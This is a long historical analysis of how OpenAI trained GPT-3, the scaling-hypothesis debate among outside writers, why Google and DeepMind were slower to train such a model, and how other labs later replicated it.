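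GPT-3's makers also doubted that prediction alone would be enough. Training gives every token equal weight, whether or not it matters, and a useful assistant has to pursue goals as well as continue a text. They proposed learning from human feedback as one remedy. GPT-3 was strong evidence that scale produced new abilities, but its makers did not expect scale to provide everything a useful assistant needs.

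### Running thousands of processors as one machine

The obvious objection to calling GPT-3 a scaled-up GPT-2 is that training it took more than changing the model's size setting. A V100 GPU has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, and GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training also has to store the latest adjustment to each parameter, a more precise copy of it and two running averages that set the size of the next step. In total, this normally comes to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes for GPT-3, which would fill 88 GPUs before any text is processed.

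The usual way to train on many GPUs is to give each one a full copy of the network and different text, then average the adjustments. That fails when a copy does not fit on one GPU, so OpenAI also had to divide the network itself. It split large matrix multiplications among several GPUs, which then exchanged their results. It also assigned different layers to different GPUs, each passing its output to the next.

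Both methods need constant traffic between GPUs, and a GPU does no useful work while it waits for data, which is why the supercomputer needed such a fast network. OpenAI also chose the exact shape of GPT-3 so that the work would divide evenly among the GPUs. It was free to do this because the scaling-law study had found that a model's shape has little effect on its loss.

Much of this was public before GPT-3. Nvidia's Megatron-LM paper of September 2019 explained how to split a transformer's matrix multiplications, and used the method to train a model with 8 billion parameters. A month later Microsoft researchers published ZeRO, which saves memory by dividing the optimiser's records among the GPUs instead of giving each a full set. In February 2020 Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model that relied on both methods. Eight months earlier, Microsoft's chief technology officer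 had judged the company to be years behind in the scale of its machine learning. A rich company could evidently catch up on much of the engineering in less than a year.

GPT-3 was ten times larger again, and the paper's list of contributions shows how much labour that took. Seventeen of the 31 authors worked on the software, numerical methods or clusters that made training possible at this size. Prafulla Dhariwal found ways to save memory by training entirely with 16-bit numbers, and Scott Gray wrote fast low-level code for the GPUs. Aditya Ramesh experimented with loss scaling, which stops very small adjustments from being rounded to zero when numbers have so few digits. By comparison, two people collected and filtered the training text. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that a participant in a workshop on GPT-3 compared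 the project to a particle accelerator experiment, which also needs teams with very different skills.

Luan told Latent Space that laboratories working at the largest scale build up "hard won knowledge", much of which they do not publish and some of which would not fit into an academic paper. He also recalled OpenAI's supercomputing team working closely with Nvidia's engineers to get as much as possible out of the chips. Luan was running his own AI company when he said this, and its value depended partly on such knowledge being rare. But the GPT-3 paper partly supports his claim that much of this knowledge goes unpublished. It explains in detail how web pages were filtered, but gives only a few sentences to how OpenAI spread the model over its GPUs.

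The main techniques were public, but a competitor could not have learned from the published papers how to make them all work together at 175 billion parameters, so the claim that nothing essential was secret goes slightly too far. The missing knowledge looks more like know-how than invention, because OpenAI was extending methods that Nvidia and Microsoft had already shown to work. The later copies of GPT-3 can help show how hard it was for others to acquire. By Luan's account, people get this knowledge only by working at the largest scale, so a laboratory would have had to start paying for large training runs before it knew how to do them well.

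## The scaling hypothesis as argued by outside writers

Two essays by people outside OpenAI strongly influenced how others explain its bet on scale. Rich Sutton published one in March 2019, a month after GPT-2 appeared, and Gwern wrote the other in 2020 in response to GPT-3. The claim that OpenAI's rivals lacked only conviction comes largely from Gwern.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computing power win in the end by a large margin. Researchers like to build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method that uses far more computing power overtakes theirs.

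Sutton's examples come from four fields. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed edge detectors with networks that learn which features to detect.

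Sutton based his case on the falling price of computing, which means that a researcher who waits a few years will have much more of it. He did not discuss budgets, though people often cite the essay as an argument for spending. Someone who agreed with him could pick a general method and wait. OpenAI instead scaled up within 15 months. GPT-3 took some 270 times as much compute as a standard run of a model the size of GPT-2. If the price of computing halved every two years, a laboratory with a fixed budget would need about 16 years to afford that increase.

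Sutton also left room for invention. Speech recognition improved, he wrote, when computing became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing grows. Both are very broad, so a reader in 2019 could not have learned from the essay that predicting text with a transformer was a better bet than, say, training programs to play video games.

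### Gwern's case for going ahead

Gwern was more specific. *The Scaling Hypothesis* is a long and digressive essay, but its main argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model's loss falls predictably as the model grows, and the curve had not bent by the time it reached GPT-3.
2. A model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand what the text is about. Gwern calls this the pretraining thesis.
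3. Large networks trained on varied data pick up abilities that nobody designed, such as GPT-3's few-shot learning.
4. Much larger models are affordable. Gwern thought that one with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million, while governments had spent more than 5,000 times GPT-3's budget on ITER, an experimental fusion reactor.
5. Therefore bigger versions of the same simple network are a realistic route to general intelligence, and the main obstacle is that few people with the money believe it.

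Gwern thought the last small improvements in prediction were the most valuable, and compared them to improvements in a person's decisions. Almost everyone can pick up a mug or walk downstairs, and people differ mainly in how they handle rare and difficult choices. One bad decision out of millions can put someone in prison, so a tiny improvement in the average decision matters a great deal if it comes from handling those choices better.

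Gwern explained the unplanned abilities as a shift from memorising to learning. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need to store a general method of addition, so memorising works well at first. But a large collection of web text contains too many sums to memorise, and the most compact way to predict them all is to add. He pointed to a similar pattern in game-playing networks. Those trained on hundreds of levels of a game got worse at other levels, while those trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. He acknowledged that researchers still argue about why this happens.

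Gwern did not find the pretraining thesis convincing until he saw GPT-3. The thesis had reminded him of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that solves AI in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. He also thought the world might not contain enough text, or that a model might spend all its capacity on facts and never learn to reason. We can learn only so much about conviction from the essay, because its best evidence, GPT-3's results, did not exist when OpenAI had to decide whether to pay for the model.

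### The strong and weak hypotheses

Gwern distinguished between a strong and a weak scaling hypothesis. The strong one, which OpenAI held, is that a suitable simple network only needs to get bigger. The weak one, which he attributed to DeepMind, is that intelligence requires many different algorithms, roughly one for each function of the brain, and that researchers have to invent each one before they can scale it up.

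Someone who holds the weak hypothesis may still want enormous computers, as DeepMind did for AlphaGo Zero, but the two hypotheses imply different research strategies. Under the strong hypothesis, a laboratory should put most of its machines into one large run, whereas under the weak one it should use them to look for better algorithms and save the large run for a proven method. Even the strong hypothesis depends on someone having already invented a design worth scaling up.

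Gwern wrote that OpenAI's competitors lacked "the courage of their convictions", and that no amount of money could make up for this. The phrase doesn't fit his description of DeepMind, which he said acted quite consistently on convictions that differed from OpenAI's. He thought Google Brain was too practical and too focused on the short term, and that most other laboratories were not interested. He suspected that Chinese companies were making money too easily from surveillance and online shopping to bother with anything else.

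His evidence was thin, since he relied on what laboratories had published and what researchers wrote on Twitter, and he qualified his verdict with "as far as I can tell". Three months after GPT-3, he could not name another dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) as large as Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. That could be because rivals did not believe in scale, or because they believed in it but lacked the machines or the know-how, or saw no product in it.

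Some of the essay's points weaken its diagnosis. Gwern observed that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind by DeepMind's methods, so it would have had little to regret if its bet had failed. A company in that position needs less courage to make such a bet than one that is already winning. He also warned readers never to underestimate the "tweaking and special sauce" involved in copying such a model.

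A footnote describes a case where belief did not help. The computer scientist Peter Norvig recalled hearing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, speak at Berkeley in about 1981. Norvig and his fellow students were so excited that they built a network from scratch. On its first real problem, it ran overnight and then for another day without reaching an answer, so they gave up. Gwern estimated that a 2020 graphics processor could have done the calculation in less than a thousandth of a second.

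Gwern also praised the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued in 1998 that nobody would let AI researchers tie up a supercomputer for years, so they would have to wait until enough computing became cheap. Moravec expected cheaper computing to allow human-like machines in the 2020s. If he was right about the cause as well as the date, large language models became possible when they did largely because hardware prices had fallen far enough, and conviction then determined who built one first.

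### GPT-3 did not halve GPT-2's loss

One of the essay's figures is wrong. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had cut GPT-2's loss by about half, from roughly 3.3 to 1.73. He worked out the first number from GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 on text held back from its training data, and he took the second from OpenAI's scaling formula. But 3.3 is in bits and 1.73 is in nats. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to

log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, or ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats.

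The loss fell 25 percent, from about 2.30 nats to 1.73. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different collections of text.

The error affects the essay's most important question. Gwern asked what a further drop of about 30 percent would bring, given how much GPT-3 had gained from a drop of 50 percent. He had in mind a model trained with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, for which the formula gives

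2.57 × (3.64 × 10⁶)^−0.048 ≈ 1.24 nats.

That is 28 percent below GPT-3. In Gwern's figures, the next step is much smaller than the last one, but with the units corrected, it is slightly larger than the last one. The correction helps his case because GPT-3's new abilities came from a smaller fall in loss than he thought.

### Whether one jump promised another

The most careful reply came from the blogger nostalgebraist in *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021). The blogger accepted that loss would keep falling, perhaps until a model had learned every pattern in the text, and that such a model would have a large share of all human abilities. The blogger disputed only that each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter. The scaling laws matter a great deal if a real gain in intelligence takes ten times as much compute, but they are a curiosity if it takes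 10¹⁰⁰ times as much. The only reason to expect a gain from the next affordable increase was a single comparison, in which GPT-3 seemed much smarter than GPT-2.

Nost did not think the comparison was sound. A prompt tests both whether a model can do a task and whether it can infer what the user wants, and larger models improve at both. Fine-tuning removes most of the need to infer what the user wants. On most tasks, a fine-tuned BERT-Large did about as well as GPT-3 with a prompt, although GPT-3 was 500 times larger. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than one would think from its scores, or most of its extra size had added very little, and it was impossible to tell which from prompting.

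OpenAI had also reported that models with 100 million parameters identify every president of the United States as George Washington. The blogger Nost gave the GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates and checked which name each model predicted next. The smaller models' top prediction was often wrong, but the right name was often among their top ten. Nost concluded from this test and from reading tens of thousands of samples that scale mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

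Another blogger, janus, answered in the comments that greater reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90, 99 or 99.9 percent of the time will complete the task with probability

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003, 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 or 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The first model is useless, and the third could do the job professionally. Nost replied that writing ordinary prose also takes many steps, yet its quality improves smoothly. Nost concluded that sudden gains should appear only on tasks where the chance of success at each step is passing through the critical range. The blogger thought this might explain GPT-3's abrupt improvement at arithmetic.

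Nost predicted that larger models would be useful but banal, and that they would achieve little through abstract reasoning. That was wrong, since language models now prove long-standing conjectures in mathematics. But their developers have added much more than size and text, so this success does not show that scaling up GPT-3 would have been enough. The objection was a good one given the evidence in 2021. A company considering a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 had one encouraging jump as evidence, so it still needed some conviction.

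### Forecasts of an arms race

Gwern wrote in 2020 that few organisations were likely to change their approach because of GPT-3, much less start an arms race. That summer, Andy Jones wrote on the forum LessWrong that he expected GPT-3 to set off projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. Jones feared an "overhang", where people have had the means to build a powerful technology for some time without realising it, so progress is very sudden once they do.

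Jones's argument was mostly about money. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computing and $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and development and a similar amount on capital investment, so any of them could have put $1 billion into a larger model. Jones also considered possible obstacles, including the supply of text and the difficulty of connecting hundreds of thousands of processors, and thought none was clearly decisive.

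One of those obstacles looks more serious than Jones allowed. By his estimate, GPT-3 needed processors worth about 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. A project 100 times larger, built with the same chips over the same period, would have used up a whole quarter's sales. No company could have arranged that in a few months, however strongly it believed in scaling.

Gwern was closer to the truth at first. On October 26, 2020, five months after GPT-3, he noted that nobody else had published a dense model bigger than Turing-NLG. Jones admitted nine months after his forecast that it had been too alarmist, and that persuading people with large budgets to fund such projects was much harder than he had thought.

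Gwern's forecast did not hold for much longer. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), he reported that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scale. He still called scaling a minority view among researchers. In October 2025 he added an answer, "Roughly, yes," to the question in his 2020 essay of whether GPT-3 would start an arms race.

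Gwern made a different mistake in 2022, when he predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out that November. In a later note he called this his most important wrong prediction and described ChatGPT as a "Sputnik moment" that panicked all the giants. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered DeepMind and Google Brain to merge and build a competitor, Gemini, although Gwern had written in 2020 that DeepMind would never bet the company on a single ambitious project.

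Gwern's forecasts about scaling curves have held up better than his forecasts about companies. He correctly expected loss to keep falling and $10 million training runs to become routine. But in 2020 he also called OpenAI's competitors too hidebound to admit their mistake until it was too late, and within two years some of them were scaling up in earnest. They seem to have been waiting for evidence rather than lacking courage.

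### Whether others would have done it anyway

If rivals accepted scaling that quickly, OpenAI's belief in it may have made little difference. Gwern debated this with another forum member in August 2020. His opponent said that companies did not need a theory of intelligence to build bigger models, because bigger models worked better and companies wanted to win customers. Nvidia had trained its 8-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft had built Turing-NLG largely to test its training software. The opponent argued that without OpenAI, such companies would have reached the same point one paper at a time, at most a few years later.

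The record before GPT-3 gives this argument some support. The largest dense language model grew from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to Turing-NLG's 17 billion a year later. At that pace, someone would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021. Another forum member plotted progress on the Penn Treebank, an old test of next-word prediction, and judged GPT-3 to be one or two years ahead of the trend.

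Gwern answered that trends continue only if someone does the work. He also proposed a rule of thumb that a research programme needs a certain amount of resources multiplied by fanaticism, so as computing gets cheaper, people with less faith can afford to try. His example was AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Companies could have paid for something like it years earlier, but nobody tried until the hardware cost about $1,000.

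His opponent replied that fanaticism had been necessary only while neural networks had no results to show. By 2020 they had plenty, so AlexNet is a poor guide to what was needed then. But the trend towards larger models is also weak evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI, because the trend began with GPT-2 and the companies that continued it had seen GPT-2's results.

My best estimate is that large language models would have arrived one to three years later without OpenAI's conviction. That delay matters little to whether they would exist at all, but Gwern argued that a few years can decide which company gets there first, and conviction may have mattered a great deal to that outcome.

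### What a public success gives away

Once OpenAI had published its results, it could not keep its belief to itself. On this point, Gwern quotes a passage about the atomic bomb from *The Human Use of Human Beings*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener thought the most important secret about the bomb was that one could be built, and that the United States had given this away by using it. He argued that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some 50% of his way" to finding it. Since many countries had able scientists and good laboratories, he expected others to build a bomb within a few years.

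By the same reasoning, OpenAI had to pay for GPT-3 without knowing whether it would work, but anyone who read the paper knew that it had. This suggests a way to test whether conviction was decisive. If rivals lacked only belief, they should have caught up about as fast as they could buy the machines, so if they took much longer, they must have lacked something else, such as know-how that OpenAI had left out of the paper.

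The test is harder to apply to GPT-3 than to the bomb, because the bomb plainly worked, whereas many people thought GPT-3 had failed. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the GPT-3 paper appeared without fanfare and met much scoffing, and that the consensus was disappointment at moderate gains from a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. Opinion changed over the next six months as people tried the model. A company that found the benchmark scores disappointing would not have taken them as evidence that scaling worked. Executives also needed to know whether enough people wanted such a model to justify spending billions, and they did not find out until ChatGPT.

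## Why Google and DeepMind did not train such a model first

Google and its subsidiary DeepMind are the best test of the claim that OpenAI's rivals lacked only conviction, because the two had nearly everything else. Google had invented the transformer and designed its own chips, the TPUs. *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out that DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, had used about half as much compute as GPT-3 later did.

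Google's electricity use also gives an idea of its resources. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2021) estimates that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. Google used 12.2 million megawatt-hours in 2019, so the whole run took less electricity than Google used in an average hour that year.

### What Google trained instead

Google was training large language models throughout this period. The table combines figures from Patterson and colleagues, a team from Google and Berkeley, with those for Gopher, which DeepMind trained after GPT-3 came out. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes Gopher.

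| Model | Parameters | Share used on each token | Training date | TPU chips and time | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 11 billion | 100% | September 2019 | 512 for 20 days | 13% |
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 100% | December 2019 | 1,024 for 30 days | 36% |
| GShard | 619 billion | 0.25% | April 2020 | 1,024 for 3 days | 4% |
| Switch Transformer | 1,500 billion | 0.1% | October 2020 | 1,024 for 27 days | 26% |
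| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 100% | 2020 | ran on GPUs | 100% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 100% | November–December 2020 | 4,096 for 38 days | 160% |

GShard seems to be more than three times the size of GPT-3, but the two parameter counts are not comparable. GPT-3 is dense, whereas GShard is sparse. Some of GShard's layers contain many alternative sub-networks, known as experts, and a small routing network picks one or two of them for each token while the rest stay idle. Adding experts therefore adds parameters but hardly any arithmetic. The number of parameters that GShard uses on a token is

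619 billion × 0.0025 ≈ 1.5 billion.

Switch Transformer, like GShard, uses only 1.5 billion parameters to process each token, about as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 does more than 100 times as much arithmetic per token. The parameters a token doesn't use are still useful, because different subnetworks, called experts, can store different knowledge, and Patterson and colleagues report that sparse models can train up to seven times faster with the same resources. Still, a sparse model with 600 billion parameters is much easier to build than a dense one of that size. GShard was also a translation system, so it could not have shown what GPT-3 showed about learning new tasks from a prompt.

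Meena is the strongest evidence that Google was willing to pay for large training runs. Google trained this chatbot months before GPT-3 appeared, using more than a third as much compute as GPT-3, although Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters. By the 6 × N × D rule, it must have processed about 7 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many as GPT-3. If Google had scaled model size and training text equally, as DeepMind recommended in 2022, the same compute would have trained a model with about 30 billion parameters. That would have been the largest dense language model in the world, nearly twice the size of the one Microsoft announced two months later.

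Google had therefore already paid for enough computing to train a record-breaking model, but used it to train a small one for a very long time. This was normal practice, and OpenAI did not publish its finding that the practice was wasteful until January 2020. In Meena's case, Google seems to have lacked the knowledge of how to scale at least as much as it lacked the will to spend.

### Noam Shazeer's plan of 2018

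At Google, Noam Shazeer wanted to build something close to GPT-3 before OpenAI had announced GPT-2. Shazeer co-invented the transformer, and OpenAI thanked him for help with GPT-2's training infrastructure. In his *Hot Chips Keynote* (2025), he showed slides from 2018 comparing two transformers trained on Wikipedia, each of which had written an article about Abraham Lincoln without having seen the real one. The model with 33 million parameters described Lincoln as "an American voodoo activist and former alcoholic". The model with 5 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-2, wrote a fluent biography of a lawyer who became president in March 1861, though it said he was born in Newark and called him the 19th president.

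The slides then dealt with the usual reasons for keeping language models small. One was a shortage of text, to which Shazeer replied that Common Crawl and similar sources held trillions of words. He cited OpenAI's work on GPT-1 as the way to use them. Another was the speed of computers. He calculated that one rented TPU, at $1.35 an hour, could train a model with a billion parameters on a billion tokens in a day. For 100 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens in a week, a laboratory would need

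6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ ÷ 604,800 seconds ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second,

or about a thousand times the speed of that TPU. The next slide read "So build a supercomputer". The last obstacle was memory, since such a model has to be split among many processors. Shazeer's answer was Mesh-TensorFlow, software that he and his colleagues had written to do this.

The plan was modest by Google's standards. It required 6 × 10²² operations, about a fifth of GPT-3's total and less than 40 percent of what DeepMind had used for AlphaGo Zero. If a thousand TPUs could have worked together as efficiently as one, the week would have cost about $227,000 at Shazeer's price. The model would have been trained on too little text for its size and would have been worse than GPT-3, but it would still have been far larger than any dense language model Google trained in the next two years.

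In 2025 Shazeer followed the old slides with a new one that read "I Told You So". Anyone choosing old slides to show will pick those whose predictions came true, but his arithmetic was specific, and he did it before anyone knew the result. So at least one person at Google, Shazeer, believed in scaling language models and knew how to do it, but he did not control enough machines.

### The Brain Credit Marketplace

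David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI and later spent a year leading Google's work on large language models, thinks Shazeer did not get the machines because of how Google Brain, the research group where Shazeer worked, shared out its chips. He told Latent Space that researchers received credits through a system called the Brain Credit Marketplace and used them to buy chip time at prices that depended on supply and demand. To run a giant job, a researcher had to persuade "like 19 or 20" colleagues not to do their own work.

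This rarely happened because the colleagues would have had to give up their experiments, and the papers that might come from them, for a project whose credit would go mostly to someone else. Luan thought the deeper problem was that Google still did research like a few friends writing a paper together. Nobody had the job of moving machines from weak projects to promising ones. If the company had given Shazeer half of its TPUs, Luan said, "they would have destroyed us".

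OpenAI had fewer machines than its rivals but gave more than half of them to GPT-3. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Sam Altman told an interviewer that having less computing power kept OpenAI "small and focused".

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, partly confirmed Luan's account. When Latent Space's hosts put it to him in the February 2026 episode *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, he said he would "somewhat agree". He recalled writing a one-page memo that called it stupid for the company to divide its computing and its best people among separate projects at Google Brain, elsewhere in Google Research and at DeepMind. The memo led to Gemini, which Google Research and DeepMind built together. But one of the projects Dean named was Chinchilla, which DeepMind published in 2022, so his memo shows that Google was still dividing its resources after GPT-3 but is weak evidence about 2019.

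Luan's evidence has a similar weakness. He saw the marketplace from the inside only after he left OpenAI, so he was inferring that it had held Google back earlier. The training record also fits his account only in part. One Google team got 1,024 chips for a month to train Meena, and another got as many for almost as long to train Switch Transformer. GPT-3's training computation would have taken 84 days on the chips that trained Meena. That is a lot to ask of colleagues, but less than three times what Meena's team got.

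None of Google Brain's runs in the table used more than 1,024 chips, though. That is the size of a TPU pod, a group of chips joined by a very fast network. According to Rae and colleagues, training within a pod was fairly simple, but spreading a model over several pods required an extra technique called pipelining. The training record doesn't show whether a pod was the most that a team could obtain under the credit system or the largest machine that was easy to use.

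Google's marketplace for chips was also connected to what its leaders believed. Dividing chips among many researchers makes sense when nobody knows which of their ideas will work. If Google's leaders had been confident about language models, they could have overruled the marketplace and given those models more chips, much as OpenAI's leaders closed small projects to concentrate on a few large ones.

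### Doubts at the top

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), a conversation at Stanford, that Google "for sure messed up" after it published the transformer in 2017. He said the company did not take the invention seriously enough or invest enough in scaling up the computing. He called OpenAI's decision to make that investment a "super smart insight", and credited it partly to people such as Sutskever who had left Google for OpenAI.

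Brin had good reason to defend Google, so his unflattering admission deserves some weight. But he was speaking about the company as a whole, and he does not seem to have followed the research closely. He recalled telling Dean, who was building up Google's work on neural networks in Brin's division, to do whatever he wanted. Dean had believed in scale for years. He wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks with many processors, and he told Latent Space that when he returned to the subject at Google in 2011, he felt the company should train much larger networks.

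Google's researchers disagreed about what to scale. Shazeer had helped invent sparse networks in 2016 because they offered more parameters without more computation, and he co-authored both the GShard and Switch Transformer papers. Luan recalled that before GPT-3, Shazeer had given a talk about wanting a model with a trillion parameters. Google trained one in October 2020, using about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. Sparse models were a reasonable bet on efficiency for a company that expected to serve billions of users. But Google was using them to save computation, and computation turned out to be the most useful thing to scale.

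The credit marketplace belonged to Google Brain, so it cannot explain why DeepMind was late. DeepMind had already devoted enormous computing power to a single project, AlphaGo Zero. In rootnodes' *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a former DeepMind researcher assumed that DeepMind had the skill and resources. The researcher thought one difference was that OpenAI "had something to prove" in 2019, because many people saw it as a company without a clear focus. DeepMind was famous for its results in Go and had less reason to gamble.

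Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, also had doubts about the science. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*, he said that large models were "almost unreasonably effective for what they are", and that how far scaling had gone surprised almost everyone, including the people who first worked on it. In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's book about Hassabis, a speaker who is almost certainly Hassabis says more bluntly that he "would have expected" a "pathetic" result if a laboratory had downloaded fourteen trillion words and trained a system on them.

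Someone who expected that would hardly have given half of his company's machines to a language model. The remark also fits Gwern's view that DeepMind thought it had to invent better algorithms first. But OpenAI was not certain either, since Amodei saw only about even odds. Even if Hassabis had put the odds at 10 percent, a company of Google's size should have been willing to spend about $5 million on a training run for that chance of such a breakthrough. Doubt alone therefore does not explain DeepMind's choice. The more important reason was probably that DeepMind would have had to put off other research, which its leaders valued highly because it had been working.

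### Fear of what a chatbot might say

Brin gave a second reason at Stanford, saying Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". A foolish or offensive answer could do more damage to a company whose main product is a trusted search engine than to a little-known laboratory.

Fear of embarrassment better explains why Google did not release a chatbot than why it did not train a larger model. Google trained its chatbot Meena but kept it from the public, so the fear did not stop the research. OpenAI was nervous enough to hold back the full GPT-2 at first, but still went on to train GPT-3.

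Caution about releasing models could have indirectly affected which projects Google chose. A company earns nothing from a model it is afraid to release, so a manager with limited chips may prefer projects that can go straight into a product. Gwern suspected that this was why Google worked on GShard, which it might be able to use in Google Translate. A large model that continued any text, true or false, had no such obvious use in 2019.

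Caution therefore seems the weakest of the three explanations for the period before GPT-3, but a stronger one for the years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. At Google Brain, the main problem was probably that the people who controlled the computing did not believe in large language models strongly enough to concentrate it on them, and the researchers who did had no control over it. DeepMind's leadership could concentrate its computing but chose to use it for other work. Both cases support the claim that conviction was scarce, if conviction means the belief of whoever allocates the computing.

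### Gopher and the length of OpenAI's lead

DeepMind changed course soon after GPT-3, and OpenAI's lead was shorter than the publication dates suggest. According to an appendix to the Gopher paper, DeepMind trained Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, for 920 hours in November and December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI published. It spent the following year testing the model on 152 tasks, studying its biases and writing up the results. It announced Gopher on December 8, 2021, more than 18 months after the GPT-3 paper (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021, *Language modelling at scale*).

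The gap between the two training runs was somewhat longer, because OpenAI must have finished training GPT-3 before it published the paper. Its supercomputer was ready by about January 2020, so the run ended between then and May. DeepMind finished training Gopher that December. OpenAI therefore had a working model seven to eleven months before DeepMind did. Comparing only the publication dates roughly doubles that lead.

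DeepMind followed OpenAI's recipe closely when it built Gopher. Rae and colleagues made two changes to GPT-2's design, one to the normalisation step and one to how the network represents token positions. They trained the model on 300 billion tokens with a context of 2,048 tokens, the same figures OpenAI had used for GPT-3. To fit 2.5 terabytes of parameters and optimiser state onto chips with 16 gigabytes of memory per core, they used methods that Nvidia and Microsoft had published before GPT-3.

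The software worked well for a first attempt at this size. By the 6 × N × D rule, training Gopher took about 5 × 10²³ operations. Spread over 4,096 chips and 920 hours, that is 37 trillion useful operations a second per chip, or 30 percent of the chip's top speed. Patterson and colleagues report 24.6 trillion for GPT-3, or 20 percent of the top speed of OpenAI's GPUs. Gopher's higher efficiency was partly due to the fast network inside Google's pods, since dividing the model and the text among the chips in a pod added only about 10 percent to the work of training.

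DeepMind also made mistakes. To save memory, it stored Gopher's parameters as 16-bit numbers and rounded them up or down at random so that small adjustments would not be lost. The team later found that this did not fully match the results of training with more precise numbers. Even so, Gopher beat the best earlier language models on about 81 percent of the 124 tasks where they could be compared. Increasing the model's size helped most with reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less with logic and mathematics.

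Some of DeepMind's knowledge may have come directly from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, had led a team at OpenAI and worked at Google Brain before he joined DeepMind, according to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*. People moved between these laboratories in both directions and brought their opinions about scaling as well as their skills.

Neither paper records when DeepMind decided to build Gopher. If it decided after reading about GPT-3, it collected 10 terabytes of text, wrote the software, secured four pods' worth of chips and started training in about six months. That would be strong evidence that it had lacked little except conviction. If the project was already under way in May 2020, DeepMind's leaders were less sceptical than Hassabis's later remarks suggest, and OpenAI won by starting earlier and giving the work a higher priority. Either way,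 missing know-how did not delay DeepMind for long. But DeepMind had Google's chips, Google's network and some of the most experienced engineers in the field, and few of the other organisations that wanted their own GPT-3 had any of these.

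## Who repeated GPT-3, how fast and with what difficulty

The GPT-3 paper showed in May 2020 that the experiment had worked. Norbert Wiener reckoned that knowing this is about half of what a follower needs. If rivals had lacked only belief, the richest of them should have had their own versions within months. DeepMind came close to that pace, finishing Gopher's training in December 2020, but companies outside Google took longer.

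The most detailed study of these followers is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written by Ben Cottier in 2022 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is dense, predicts text and took at least 10²³ operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Several companies built such models in 2021. But the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself was Meta's OPT-175B, published in May 2022, 23 months after the original.

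### Dense models outside Google

The last column of this table compares training compute with GPT-3's, using the 6 × N × D rule.

| Model | Published | Months after GPT-3 | Parameters | Training tokens | Who paid | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | 11 | 200 billion | about 40 billion | Huawei and the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, China | 15% |
| HyperCLOVA | May 2021 | 12 | 204 billion | 150 billion for a version with 82 billion parameters | Naver, South Korea | 23% for that version |
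| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | August 2021 | 14 | 178 billion | 300 billion | AI21 Labs, Israel | 102% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 16 | 530 billion | 270 billion | Microsoft and Nvidia | 273% |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 | 175 billion | 300 billion | Meta | 100% |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 25 | 176 billion | 366 billion | The French state, with the company Hugging Face | 123% |

Huawei's PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on less than a seventh as much text. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) leaves it off its list of GPT-3-like models but includes HyperCLOVA, presumably because of the larger version, since the smaller one falls short of the paper's threshold. PanGu-α worked mainly in Chinese and HyperCLOVA mainly in Korean, so their scores are hard to compare with GPT-3's.

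Jurassic-1, from the startup AI21, was the first model in the table to match GPT-3 in both size and training compute. It appeared nine months before Meta's model. If AI21 could find the money, lack of money can hardly have held Meta back. Microsoft and Nvidia used almost three times GPT-3's compute, two years after each had published a method for training very large networks.

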